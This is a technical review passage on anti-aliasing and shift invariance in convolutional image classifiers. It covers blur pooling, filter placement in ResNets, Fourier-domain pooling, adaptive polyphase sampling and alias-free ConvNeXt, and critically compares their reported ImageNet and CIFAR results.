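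Zhang's blur comes after a ReLU, but the ReLUs in later layers can still cause aliasing. Azulay and Weiss show that the layers after a stride-2 step are equivalent to the same layers running on the full grid, with their kernels spread out by a factor of two, followed by subsampling at the very end. In this equivalent network, the later ReLUs act between the blur and the subsampling, so any high frequencies they create reach the subsampling unfiltered. How much harm this does depends on the learned weights and thresholds, so the architecture alone does not guarantee stability. Michaeli and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the ReLU with polynomials, which create new frequencies only up to a known limit.

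Blur pooling guarantees only a narrow form of shift invariance. With wrapped edges, shifting the input to a blur-pooling step does not change the mean of the feature map directly after it, but this guarantee ends at the next nonlinearity. The whole network is exactly invariant to cyclic shifts by multiples of its total stride (32 pixels for ResNet-50), with or without the blur. For all other shifts, the filters reduce aliasing but do not eliminate it, and ResNet-50's first convolution has no filter. Shifting a crop also brings new content into the image, which filtering cannot undo. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) calls low-pass filtering a good approximation of shift invariance.

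How closely blur pooling approximates shift invariance depends on the task. In *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026) trained four ResNets on CIFAR-10 with ten random seeds each. A three-weight blur raised ResNet-50's consistency from 89.0% to 97.4%, with a spread of only 0.2 points between seeds, and its accuracy from 90.1% to 94.1%. The effect is much larger than on ImageNet, and the repeated runs make the evidence more reliable than a single run would. Still, none of the four blurred networks exceeded 98.1% consistency, while methods that use the feature map's content to choose which grid of samples to keep, such as the one in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020), reached 100% in the same tests.

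## Where to filter and how sharply

Blur pooling puts a fixed filter before almost every downsampling step. A convolution could also learn to blur, since [1,2,1]/4 is one possible setting of its weights. The fixed filters would therefore be useful only in layers where training doesn't already produce such weights.

### Whether trained networks filter for themselves

*How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2021) describes two experiments that looked for learned filtering. In the first, each image was a 32 by 32 wave pattern with one of 20 horizontal and one of 20 vertical frequencies, a random position and some noise. A network had to identify which of the 400 frequency combinations the image contained. Each halving of a feature map's resolution cuts the number of frequency combinations it can distinguish to a quarter, so after two halvings a single feature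 map can separate only about 25. A 20-layer ResNet with two halvings still reached 99.2% accuracy, and ResNets did better than fully connected networks, which don't downsample.

Ribeiro and Schön suggest that the network compensates for aliasing by using many channels, the parallel feature maps within a layer. At stride 2, waves of 0.4 and 0.1 cycles per pixel can produce the same samples. But if one channel's filter responds only to the fast wave and another's only to the slow one, later layers can distinguish the waves by channel. Adding channels did improve accuracy on noisy patterns, while adding layers did not.

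In the second experiment, Ribeiro and Schön compared the frequencies in the feature maps of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-34 just before and after each subsampling step. When subsampling halves a map's width and height, each frequency component of the coarse map is the average of four components of the fine map, three of which have frequencies too high for the coarse map to represent. They counted a component as aliased if any of those three contributed more than a tenth of the coarse map's largest component.

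By this measure, roughly half of all components were aliased, and the share was higher in the last layers, so training had not produced reliable low-pass filters. In most of the aliased components, several frequencies had merged, which makes the original harder to recover.

However, the aliased share was almost identical for correctly and incorrectly classified images. Ribeiro and Schön conclude that aliasing has little to do with whether a network classifies an ordinary test image correctly. But they compared images within a single network, and measuring how accurate a network trained without aliasing would be requires training networks with and without filters.

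### Why strided skip connections are the weak point

Vasconcelos, Larochelle and colleagues trained anti-aliased residual networks in *An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks* (2020) and developed the theory further a year later in *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*. They start from kernel size. A kernel with a single weight $w$ turns $x[n]$ into $w\,x[n]$, which multiplies every frequency by $w$, so a low-pass filter needs at least two weights. A 1 by 1 convolution can mix channels but cannot learn to blur, because it never combines neighbouring positions.

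A ResNet consists of blocks, each of which adds its input to the output of its convolutions through a side path called a skip connection. When a block halves the resolution, the skip connection has to halve it too, using a 1 by 1 convolution at stride 2. That convolution uses only one position in four. ResNet-50 has three of these strided skip connections.

To find other weak points, Vasconcelos and colleagues define an "aliasing critical path" for each subsampling step. The path runs back from the step to the nearest earlier nonlinearity or skip-connection sum. Both operations can introduce high frequencies, and the layers on this path are the last that can remove them. Earlier layers can help by smoothing heavily, but a ReLU may reintroduce high frequencies afterward.

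On this account, ResNet-50's first convolution needs no added filter because its 7 by 7 kernel is large enough to blur. The main path of a downsampling block has a 3 by 3 convolution, which can blur a little. The strided skip connection has only a 1 by 1 convolution, which cannot blur because it covers a single position.

### Before or after the convolution

Zhang blurs and subsamples after the ReLU, whereas Vasconcelos and colleagues do both before it, leaving the ReLU where the original network had it. Their filter can go directly before the convolution ("pre-filter") or directly after it ("post-filter"). They argue that high frequencies created by a ReLU are harmless until the next subsampling step, so blurring right after the ReLU discards useful detail too early.

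This argument works for preserving detail but not for shift invariance. In Azulay and Weiss's spike example, a ReLU after the blur and subsampling made the sums differ, even without further subsampling. Vasconcelos and colleagues base their case on accuracy and corruption error rather than consistency under shifts.

The choice between pre-filter and post-filter matters less. Convolutions can be swapped without changing the result, apart from edge effects, so both orders can compute the same output from the same weights. They differ in training because a post-filter smooths the error signal before it reaches the learned weights. On the skip connections, the best pre-filter gave 77.14% accuracy and the best post-filter 77.15%. For a 1 by 1 convolution, filtering first takes less computation because the convolution runs only at the positions kept after downsampling.

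### The placement experiment

Vasconcelos and colleagues added post-filters to one part of ResNet-50 at a time and trained each version on ImageNet with three random seeds. The unfiltered network had a mean accuracy of 76.49%.

| Filtered part | 3 weights | 5 weights | 7 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strided skip connections | 77.15% | 77.12% | 76.83% |
| Strided convolutions in the main path | 76.88% | 76.83% | 76.74% |
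| Max pooling | 76.56% | 76.43% | 76.35% |
| First convolution | 76.10% | 75.72% | 75.47% |
| Every convolution | 73.91% | 70.71% | 68.00% |

The results fall in the order expected from the critical-path argument. Filtering three skip connections gains 0.66 points, filtering the main path gains 0.39, and filtering the first convolution loses 0.39. The full design filters the skip connections, the main path and the max pooling, but not the first convolution. It reaches 77.47%, a gain of 0.98 points, with a spread of 0.12 between seeds. The gains from filtering each part separately add up to 1.12 points, so they overlap very little.

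Filtering every convolution is harmful, and applying a seven-weight filter on both sides of every convolution lowers accuracy to 61.52%. Blurring helps only at a few steps where the network is about to discard positions, and elsewhere it removes detail the network could have used.

EfficientNet-B0 has no skip connections alongside its strided layers, and its critical paths contain 3 by 3 filters, so under the same theory, added anti-aliasing filters should help it less than they help ResNet-50. According to *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, adding them raised its accuracy from 76.40% to 76.65%, about a quarter of the gain for ResNet-50. EfficientNet's activation function is also smoother than ReLU and creates fewer high frequencies, so kernel size may not be the only reason for the smaller gain.

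A convolution with a kernel large enough to blur its input won't necessarily learn to do so. Vasconcelos and colleagues also tested a ResNet-18 on few-shot classification, where a network has to recognise new classes from a handful of examples. Its first convolution had a 5 by 5 kernel and a stride of 2, and its images were only 84 pixels wide. A three-weight filter before this layer raised average validation accuracy over eight datasets from 75.3% to 77.0%, but the same filter after the layer lowered it to 74.2%. A filter can prevent false detail but can't preserve real detail that is too fine for the coarser grid, and removing the stride worked best, at 77.9%.

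A wide kernel in the first layer also reduces noise. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) derives a scaling law in which the noise energy leaving the first layer falls with the square of the kernel width and with the square of the anti-aliased downsampling factor. This is an effect of averaging, since the mean of $k \times k$ independent noise values has $1/k^2$ of their variance.

### How much of the ImageNet-C gain comes from the filters

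The full design has an mCE of 70.0 on ImageNet-C, compared with 73.4 for blur pooling and 76.7 for the published ResNet-50. *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* presents the design as a large improvement over both. But the three networks come from three different training codes. The 2020 version of the paper includes a row that the later comparison lacks, for an unfiltered ResNet-50 trained for the same 90 epochs in the same code as the filtered ones:

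| ResNet-50 | Training code | mCE | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filters | Hendrycks and Dietterich's published result | 76.7 | 23.9% |
| Blur pooling | Zhang's | 73.4 | 23.0% |
| No filters | TensorFlow | 71.4 | 23.5% |
| Skip connections filtered | TensorFlow | 70.9 | 22.9% |
| Main path filtered | TensorFlow | 71.6 | 23.2% |
| Max pooling filtered | TensorFlow | 72.0 | 23.4% |
| All three filtered | TensorFlow | 70.0 | 22.5% |

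The filters account for 1.4 of the 6.7 points between 76.7 and 70.0. The change in training code accounts for the other 5.3 and by itself lowered the corruption error for fog from 66 to 50. The later paper's supplement also reports a score of 71.2 for an unfiltered network trained for 180 epochs, so longer training hardly changes the baseline.

Vasconcelos and colleagues reached an mCE of 70.0, compared with 73.4 for Zhang's blur pooling, but they started from a stronger baseline. Their unfiltered TensorFlow network already beats Zhang's filtered one. Measured from their own baselines, Zhang's filters lowered mCE by 3.0 points and those of Vasconcelos and colleagues by 1.4. Neither comparison shows which filter placement is better, since the baselines differ and a weaker one is easier to improve.

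Even the 1.4 points may overstate the gain in robustness. They correspond to a drop of about 1.1 points in raw error on corrupted images, while error on clean images fell by 1.0 point, so the improvement comes mostly from the filtered network being more accurate overall.

The change in error also varied by corruption. Corruption error fell by seven points for frost, which accounts for more than a third of the total improvement, but by one point for each type of noise. It rose by two points for motion blur and one for pixelation. None of the five partly filtered designs has a comparable drop for frost, so some of that drop could be chance. Each network compared is the one with median clean accuracy among three seeds, and there is no figure for how much mCE varies between seeds.

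The filters add no learned weights, and Vasconcelos and colleagues say they require little computation. There is good evidence that they improve clean accuracy, since the gain of about a point held over three seeds and varied with filter placement as predicted. The same experiments support only a small gain on corrupted images.

### Filters that adapt to the content

Zou and colleagues replace the fixed filter with one that the network computes from the feature map itself. They divide the channels into eight groups. For each position $(i,j)$ and group $g$, a small convolution predicts a set of weights $w$, typically 3 by 3, and the layer uses them to average the neighbourhood:

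$$Y^{g}_{i,j} = \sum_{p,q} w^{p,q}_{i,j,g}\; X^{c}_{i+p,\,j+q},$$

where $c$ is any channel in the group. A softmax function makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. The trained filters blur strongly around detailed areas, such as background trees and the outlines of birds, and weakly in smooth areas.

The softmax makes each filter's weights positive and makes them sum to one. This doesn't guarantee that the filter is low-pass, although Zou and colleagues say it does. A filter with all its weight in the centre leaves the input unchanged, and the filter [0.5, 0, 0.5] passes the highest frequency the grid can represent at full strength, with its sign reversed. The design allows the network to blur where that lowers the training loss, but doesn't force it to prevent aliasing.

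Adaptive filtering improves on a fixed blur. On ResNet-101 trained under identical settings, a 3 by 3 adaptive filter reached 79.0% accuracy and 91.8% consistency, compared with 78.4% and 91.6% for a fixed filter of the same size. A 5 by 5 adaptive filter reached 78.6% accuracy and 92.2% consistency, so widening the filter still raises consistency but lowers accuracy.

Tests with a smaller ResNet-18 on 112-pixel images suggest that adapting the filter by position matters most. Predicting one filter for the whole image gave the same 66.7% accuracy as a fixed blur but lowered consistency from 79.8% to 78.7%. Predicting a separate filter for each position raised accuracy to 67.7% and consistency to 80.3%, and separate filters for channel groups raised them to 68.0% and 80.9%.

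The adaptive filters add 2.9% to 7.8% to a ResNet's parameter count and raise ResNet-101's time per image from 4.3 to 6.4 milliseconds. Some of the accuracy may come from the added capacity. Zou and colleagues tested this by widening the layers instead to add a similar number of parameters, which gave 67.7% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for the filters.

### Blur that gets stronger with depth

Hossain, Teng and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function*, vary the filter by layer instead of by position. In three trained networks, they found that deeper feature maps have more of their energy at high frequencies, which fits Ribeiro and Schön's finding that aliasing is densest in the last layers. They therefore apply a Gaussian blur at each downsampling step and learn its width $\sigma$ during training, requiring $\sigma$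 to increase with depth. In ResNet-101, $\sigma$ is initialized at 0.5 for the first step and 2.5 for the fifth.

The kernel always has 3 by 3 weights, though, which limits what a larger $\sigma$ can do. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the weights along one dimension are about [0.11, 0.79, 0.11]. At $\sigma = 2.5$, they are about [0.32, 0.35, 0.32], which is almost a box filter and passes the highest frequency at 30% of its strength. The fixed filter [1,2,1]/4 removes that frequency completely. Beyond a $\sigma$ of about 0.85, widening the Gaussian makes this short kernel worse at blocking the highest frequency, though better at blocking those in the middle of the range.

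Hossain and colleagues also replace the ReLU with an activation function that equals ReLU up to a learned value $\alpha$, then gradually flattens to a constant $2\alpha$ for large inputs. With $\alpha = 9$, an input of 10 becomes 9.95, and any input above about 43 becomes 18. They call this a secondary low-pass filter, but it is better described as a limit on large values, because it acts on one value at a time and can't average neighbouring positions.

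They tested their combined method, blur pooling, and the filters of Zou and colleagues on ImageNet-C, a benchmark Zou and colleagues had not used. The errors below are averaged over 17 corruptions rather than the usual 15, and appear to be raw error rates, not scores divided by AlexNet's. The last column is corrupted error minus clean error.

| ResNet-101 | Clean error | Corrupted error | Difference |
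|---|---|---|---|
| No filters | 22.6% | 61.1% | 38.5 |
| Blur pooling, [1,4,6,4,1] | 22.6% | 58.5% | 35.9 |
| Content-adaptive filters | 20.7% | 58.0% | 37.4 |
| Depth-dependent blur with new activation | 18.6% | 56.4% | 37.8 |

The depth-dependent method has the lowest error on corrupted images, 4.7 points below the unfiltered network. But its clean error is also 4.1 points lower, so corruption reduces its accuracy nearly as much as it reduces the unfiltered network's. Blur pooling narrows the gap between clean and corrupted error the most. The depth-dependent method's clean gain is far larger than other anti-aliasing methods achieve on ImageNet, and another group needs to replicate it.

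The depth-dependent blur seems to contribute little to shift stability by itself. With an ordinary ReLU, its consistency under diagonal shifts of up to 64 pixels was 91.2%, about the same as blur pooling's 91.3%. Adding the new activation raised consistency to 94.1%. There is no ImageNet-C result for the blur alone.

Hossain and colleagues' method adds only a few learned parameters, but it lengthens a training epoch from 16.3 to 22.6 minutes. Their network converges in slightly fewer epochs, so its total training time is about 20% above the ordinary network's. Zou and colleagues' adaptive filters take 24.9 minutes per epoch on the same system.

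### Sharp cut-offs in the Fourier domain

A Fourier transform avoids the gradual slope of a short blur. It converts the whole feature map into a list of frequencies, from which a layer can delete exactly those that the coarse grid can't represent. Zhendong Zhang (2021), in *Frequency Pooling*, who is not the Richard Zhang of blur pooling, built a downsampling layer that does this in three steps:

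1. Transform the feature map into its frequencies.
2. Keep the lower half in each direction and discard the rest.
3. Transform the smaller set back, which gives a map of half the width and height.

Zhendong Zhang proves that, of all alias-free methods, frequency pooling allows the most accurate reconstruction of the original map. It loses only the discarded frequencies, which no alias-free method can recover because they are independent of the kept ones.

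Zhendong Zhang also proves a form of shift equivariance for frequency pooling. A cyclic shift changes the phase of each frequency but not its strength, so deleting frequencies before or after the shift gives the same result. Because a one-pixel shift becomes half a position on the coarse grid, the proof compares the maps after interpolating them back to full size. It covers any number of ordinary layers followed by one frequency pooling. It fails for networks with two or more frequency poolings, because the nonlinearities between them act on a coarse grid, where they aren't equivariant to half-position shifts. When the coarse map has an even width, as most do, exact equivariance also requires deleting one more frequency, which he chose to keep.

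He trained ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes with 500 images each. Convolutions normally treat the area outside the picture as zeros, but he also tried circular padding, which wraps the picture around:

| Downsampling in ResNet-50 | Accuracy | Consistency, zero padding | Consistency, circular padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.44% | 80.17% | 87.97% |
| Blur pooling | 76.12% | 82.26% | 87.77% |
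| Frequency pooling | 76.05% | 82.63% | 91.01% |

With ordinary zero padding, the exact cut-off is hardly better than a short blur. Its advantage appears with circular padding, which the proof assumes.

Another test varied the cut-off on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images. Keeping only the lowest quarter of frequencies instead of the lowest half reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 73.9% to 62.6%, while consistency stayed at about 57.5%. Once the filter had removed the aliasing frequencies, removing more lowered accuracy without improving consistency. Zhendong Zhang did not test ImageNet-C.

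Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, used the same cut-off, but to stabilise training on images altered to fool the network. Under ordinary training it had little effect. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 74.38% to 74.70%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.08% to 94.66%. They concluded that removing aliasing isn't enough to make a network robust.

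### Ringing

Cutting off frequencies abruptly is equivalent to convolving the feature map with $\sin(x)/x$, whose ripples shrink with distance but never stop. These ripples appear as faint repeated lines beside sharp edges, an effect called ringing.

A signal of eight values shows how it arises. Let the input be the edge [0,0,0,0,1,1,1,1], with wrapped ends. Blurring with [1,2,1]/4 and keeping the even positions gives [0.25, 0, 0.75, 1]. The Fourier method keeps the mean, 0.5, and the slowest wave, and gives

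$$[0.25,\ -0.10,\ 0.75,\ 1.10].$$

The output undershoots 0 on one side of the edge and overshoots 1 on the other. A feature map has no negative values after a ReLU, so the −0.10 is an artefact of the filter.

Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, reduce the ringing by weakening the higher frequencies gradually before the cut. They multiply the frequencies by a Hamming window, a smooth curve that is highest in the middle:

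$$H(n) = \alpha - (1-\alpha)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi n}{N}\right), \qquad \alpha = \tfrac{25}{46} \approx 0.54,$$

where $N$ is the number of frequencies and the lowest is in the centre, at $n = N/2$. The gain is 1 there and falls to 0.54 at the coarse grid's limit, where the cut removes everything else. In the example, the window multiplies the slowest wave by 0.87, and the output becomes [0.28, −0.02, 0.72, 1.02]. The overshoot shrinks from 0.10 to 0.02, at the price of a slightly softer edge. Grabinski and colleagues call the method ASAP, for aliasing and spectral artifact-free pooling.

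They report large gains on ImageNet-C, here as accuracy, so higher is better:

| Network | Clean, ordinary | Clean, ASAP | Corrupted, ordinary | Corrupted, sharp cut-off | Corrupted, ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.6% | 69.5% | 34.4% | 40.2% | 40.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 77.1% | 40.8% | 50.5% | 50.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.3% | 78.1% | 46.1% | 52.9% | 53.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.3% | 79.7% | 45.2% | 48.5% | 49.0% |
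| MobileNetV2 | 71.4% | 66.8% | 34.1% | 34.7% | 35.1% |

The ten-point gain for ResNet-50 would be the largest of any filter discussed here, but the comparison has the same weakness as the one between 76.7 and 70.0. The ordinary networks use PyTorch's published weights, whereas Grabinski and colleagues trained each of the others once themselves. A change of training code alone improved ResNet-50's mCE by 5.3 points without any filter, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain comes from the pooling.

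Their CIFAR-10 results are a fairer test because they trained every version with the same settings and five random seeds. ASAP raised accuracy on corrupted images from 76.9% to 78.7% for ResNet-18 and from 75.7% to 78.9% for its variant PreAct-ResNet-18, but only from 71.3% to 71.6% for MobileNetV2. The first two gains are well beyond the spread between seeds. They also depend on the training recipe. On PreAct-ResNet-18, the sharp cut-off alone added 2.7 points in these experiments but only 0.3 in the 2022 paper.

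Ringing itself seems to do little harm to classification. In Grabinski and colleagues' results, the sharp cut-off already provides most of the gain in robustness to corruptions, although they introduce ASAP as adding a robustness that the sharp cut-off lacked. ASAP, which smooths the cut-off, adds 0.1 to 0.5 points on ImageNet-C and 0.1 to 0.6 on CIFAR-10. Neither Fourier method adds parameters, but the transforms roughly double the training time.

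## Exact shift invariance

Filtering makes a network less sensitive to shifts but doesn't guarantee that its output stays the same. Such a guarantee requires a proof that no shift in a stated set changes the output for any image. The proof depends only on the architecture, so the guarantee holds before training and for images unlike any in the training set.

Azulay and Weiss call exact shift invariance "full translation invariance". Their example is a classifier that uses only the strength of each frequency in an image, which a cyclic shift doesn't change. Because exact invariance keeps the class scores the same under a shift, the size of the margin between them doesn't affect whether the prediction changes.

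Guarantees of exact shift invariance differ in which shifts they cover. Adaptive polyphase sampling covers cyclic shifts by any whole number of pixels, and alias-free convnets also cover fractional ones. Neither covers crop shifts, and Shifman and Weiss could still fool models built for cyclic shifts 11% of the time with a realistic one-pixel shift.

### Choosing the grid by its content

A stride-2 layer keeps the even positions and discards the odd ones, although either set would halve the resolution equally well. Chaman and Dokmanić use this freedom in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*. The values on one possible subsampling grid form a polyphase component. A row has two of them at stride 2, and an image has four, or $s^2$ at stride $s$. Adaptive polyphase sampling works in three steps:

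1. Split the feature map into its polyphase components $y_{ij}$.
2. Compute the norm of each component, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values over all channels.
3. Keep the component with the largest norm and discard the others.

For example, in the row [3,0,1,4,0,2] with wrapped ends, counting from zero, the even positions hold [3,1,0], with squares that sum to 10, and the odd positions hold [0,4,2], with squares that sum to 20. The layer keeps [0,4,2] because its sum of squares is larger. Shifting the row right by one place gives [2,3,0,1,4,0]. The even positions then hold [2,0,4] and the odd positions hold [3,1,0], so the layer keeps [2,0,4]. These are the same three values in the same cyclic order, moved by one place. An ordinary stride-2 layer would have kept [3,1,0] before the shift and [2,0,4] after it.

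The same reasoning works for any row of even length. A one-pixel cyclic shift swaps the values on the odd and even grids, so both versions of the row have the same two components, apart from a cyclic shift within each. A norm doesn't depend on the order of the values, so the same component has the largest norm in both versions.

A later ReLU cannot undo this. In Azulay and Weiss's spike example, the blurred and subsampled signals had equal sums but different values, so a threshold made their sums differ. Here both signals contain the same values, so their sums stay equal. Subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU turns [0,4,2] into [0,3,1] and [2,0,4] into [1,0,3], and both sum to 4. If every downsampling layer selects its grid in this way and the network ends in global average pooling, the whole network is invariant.

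To keep the feature maps aligned, all channels in a layer use the same grid, and the strided skip connection in a residual block uses the grid selected in the main path, so that the two paths are added at matching positions. The rule for selecting the grid matters much less. Chaman and Dokmanić tried selecting the grid with the largest or smallest value of several norms on CIFAR-10, with nine random seeds for each rule, and mean accuracy stayed between 93.9% and 94.1%.

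Polyphase sampling still aliases high frequencies into false low ones, but the false ones are the same wherever the image is positioned. A network can therefore be exactly invariant to these shifts without anti-aliasing, although blurring before choosing the grid can still improve accuracy.

### What polyphase sampling gains

Chaman and Dokmanić trained ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet with circular padding and without random shifts, then tested them on cyclic shifts of up to 32 pixels:

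| Downsampling in ResNet-18 | Consistency | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4% | 64.9% |
| 3 by 3 blur | 86.5% | 67.0% |
| 5 by 5 blur | 87.9% | 66.9% |
| Polyphase | 100% | 67.1% |
| Polyphase with 3 by 3 blur | 99.996% | 67.4% |

The missing 0.004% is two images out of 50,000. Each had two polyphase components with exactly the same norm, and the tie broke differently after a shift.

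Polyphase sampling raises accuracy by about two points here, but the ordinary network was trained without shifted images. When Chaman and Dokmanić added random shifts to training on CIFAR-10, the ordinary ResNet-18 reached 94.3% accuracy and the one with polyphase sampling and a blur reached 94.6%. For ResNet-50, the ordinary network was slightly more accurate, at 94.8% compared with 94.4%. The accuracy gain therefore came mostly from an invariance that networks can also learn from shifted training images. Polyphase sampling still gave higher consistency than the ordinary networks, which reached only about 98%.

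Polyphase sampling remains exactly shift invariant on images unlike those it was trained on. When Chaman and Dokmanić turned the CIFAR-10 test images upside down, the consistency of a ResNet-18 with a 5 by 5 blur fell from 98.2% to 89.2%, and that of one trained on shifted images fell from 97.8% to 84.9%. The network with polyphase sampling stayed at 100%. Its predictions on the upside-down images were still wrong more than half the time, with an accuracy of 44.8%, slightly below the blurred network's 46.2%.

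Every map that a layer halves must also have an even width and height. An odd number of positions arranged in a ring can't be divided into two equal grids, so a shift changes the components near the seam. On 30 by 30 images, which produce odd-sized maps inside the network, consistency was 98.1%, about the same as for the 5 by 5 blur.

The image borders matter more, because a shift brings in new values there and each layer spreads the difference further into the feature map. With ordinary zero padding and random crop shifts on CIFAR-10, the consistency of ResNet-18 was 90.8% unmodified, 95.1% with either polyphase sampling or a 5 by 5 blur, and 96.3% with both. Under these conditions, polyphase sampling has no advantage over the blur for this network, though the two methods complement each other.

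Computing the norms adds some time. One forward pass of ResNet-18 takes 11.9 milliseconds instead of 8.2.

In *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022), the downsampling layer learns how to choose its sampling grid. With this layer, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 were more accurate and more consistent under ordinary crop shifts on ImageNet than with blur pooling, but they weren't exactly invariant because of the image borders. *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) adds a matching upsampling layer for networks that output an image, such as a reconstructed MRI or CT scan.

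### Shifts between pixels

Polyphase sampling works for whole-pixel shifts because they only rearrange the pixel values, but a half-pixel shift creates new values. For example, the row [1, −0.5, −0.5], whose ends wrap around, samples a wave that repeats every three pixels. Shifting that wave by half a pixel gives [0.5, −1, 0.5], and no choice of grid can recover the first row from the second.

Michaeli and colleagues handle these shifts by treating every feature map as samples of a continuous signal. The activation function causes difficulty because it can create frequencies that the sampling grid cannot represent, but convolutions and downsampling with a sharp cut-off in the Fourier domain do not.

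Polynomials are a natural replacement, but applying one directly to the samples doesn't guarantee exact shift invariance. Chaman and Dokmanić state a theorem that, after ideal filtering, raising the values to any whole power keeps the sums of the two shifted maps equal, but this holds for squares and fails for cubes. The squares of [1, −0.5, −0.5] and [0.5, −1, 0.5] both sum to 1.5, while their cubes sum to 0.75 and −0.75. Cubing a wave adds a component at three times its frequency. Here that component completes one cycle per sample, so sampling turns it into a constant whose sign depends on where the samples fall.

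The alias-free activation of Michaeli and colleagues prevents this by working on a finer grid. For a polynomial of degree $d$, it has four steps:

1. Upsample the map by a factor of $(d+1)/2$, filling in the values of the continuous signal between the samples.
2. Apply the polynomial to every value.
3. Remove all frequencies above the original grid's limit.
4. Downsample to the original size.

For a cube, $d = 3$ and the upsampling factor is 2. The row [1, −0.5, −0.5] becomes [1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5], and cubing gives [1, 0.125, −0.125, −1, −0.125, 0.125]. This is a wave of amplitude 0.75 at the original frequency plus one of amplitude 0.25 at three times that frequency. The fast component would be constant on the original grid, but on the finer grid it alternates in sign from one value to the next, so the filter can remove it. Downsampling what remains gives [0.75, −0.375, −0.375].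 The same steps turn [0.5, −1, 0.5] into [0.375, −0.75, 0.375]. Both outputs sum to zero, and they sample the same wave half a pixel apart.

The upsampling factor comes from a short calculation. Let $B$ be the highest frequency the original grid can represent. The upsampled grid has a sampling rate of $(d+1)B$. A polynomial of degree $d$ multiplies at most $d$ copies of the signal together, so its output contains no frequency above $dB$. Any frequency $f$ that is too high for the finer grid appears at $(d+1)B - f$, and since $f \le dB$,

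$$(d+1)B - f \;\ge\; (d+1)B - dB \;=\; B.$$

Some aliasing occurs on the finer grid, but all of it falls at or above $B$, where the filter removes it. A ReLU's sharp corner creates arbitrarily high frequencies, so no finite upsampling factor keeps all of the aliasing at or above $B$.

The four steps give the same output as applying the polynomial to the continuous signal, filtering the result and then sampling it. A function that acts separately at each point of a continuous signal commutes with a shift by any distance, including a fraction of a pixel, because it does not depend on a grid. If every layer has this property, shifting the picture by $\Delta$ pixels only moves the continuous signal that the last feature map samples. Global average pooling returns the mean of that signal, which does not depend on $\Delta$.

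### The alias-free convnet on ImageNet

Michaeli and colleagues built their network from ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022 that borrows several features from transformers. They trained it after each change:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | Consistency, half-pixel shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt with circular padding | 82.12% | 94.8% | 92.0% |
| + polynomial activation | 81.77% | 95.1% | 92.7% |
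| + filtered downsampling | 78.99% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| + extra activation in the first layer | 81.51% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| + alias-free normalisation | 80.66% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| + upsampling around each activation | 81.04% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt with polyphase sampling | 82.11% | 99.998% | 93.2% |

Filtered downsampling initially lowers ConvNeXt's accuracy by almost three points. The network's first layer reduces the image's resolution fourfold with no activation before it, so adding a filter there amounts to shrinking the image before the network processes it. An extra activation before the filter recovers most of the loss, because it can convert some fine detail into lower frequencies that pass through the filter.

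The normalisation layer is the other source of lost accuracy. ConvNeXt normally rescales each position of a feature map by its own factor, which creates new frequencies, as an activation function does. The alias-free version divides the whole map by one number.

The network stayed at 97% until the last change, even with ideal filters at every downsampling step and a polynomial activation. Aliasing in the activations accounted for the missing three points, which fits Azulay and Weiss's explanation of why blur pooling only partly solves the problem. The complete network is also equivariant internally. After a half-pixel shift, its feature maps matched almost exactly once realigned, while those of the ordinary and polyphase networks differed by at least 50% in every layer tested.

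Michaeli and colleagues also measured worst-case accuracy over three sets of cyclic shifts:

| Network | No shift | Whole pixels, 1 to 31 | Half-pixel steps, up to 31.5 | Fractions up to one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt with circular padding | 82.12% | 76.63% | 73.65% | 77.82% |
| With polyphase sampling | 82.11% | 82.11% | 79.68% | 76.31% |
| Alias-free | 81.04% | 81.04% | 81.04% | 81.04% |

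The last column uses fractions with denominators up to 12. On these shifts, the polyphase network does worse than the ordinary one, so its exact invariance to whole-pixel shifts doesn't protect it against fractional ones. The half-pixel column makes the polyphase network look more robust than it is. Michaeli and Soudry point out that many half-pixel shifts differ from one another by whole pixels, and a polyphase network treats all of those as the same. In two dimensions, the thousands of shifts in that column are only four distinct cases for the network.

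The alias-free guarantee assumes that the shifted picture comes from ideal interpolation of a signal with no frequencies above the grid's limit. A camera's lens makes this assumption more realistic by blurring the scene before the sensor samples it. However, the camera's software then processes the picture nonlinearly, which may break equivariance before the picture reaches any network, as Michaeli and colleagues acknowledge.

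Cyclic shifts are also realistic in a few settings. Turning a 360-degree camera shifts its panorama cyclically, and moving an object over a uniform background, as in a retinal scan, looks the same as a cyclic shift.

Outside these conditions the network is not guaranteed to be shift-invariant, but it still does better than the alternatives. When Michaeli and colleagues shifted pictures with the cruder bilinear interpolation, the network led the alternatives by more than four points on their largest set of shifts. Under crop shifts of up to ten pixels, its worst-case accuracy was 2.9 points above that of the ordinary network with circular padding and 2 points above that of the polyphase network.

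The method lowers clean accuracy by about one point and requires much more computation. Training took 418 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 84 for the ordinary ConvNeXt and 93 with polyphase sampling. Classifying one image took 9.16 milliseconds instead of 1.39. Michaeli and colleagues expect specialised GPU code for the upsampling and filtering to close much of the gap.

### Why transformers lose equivariance

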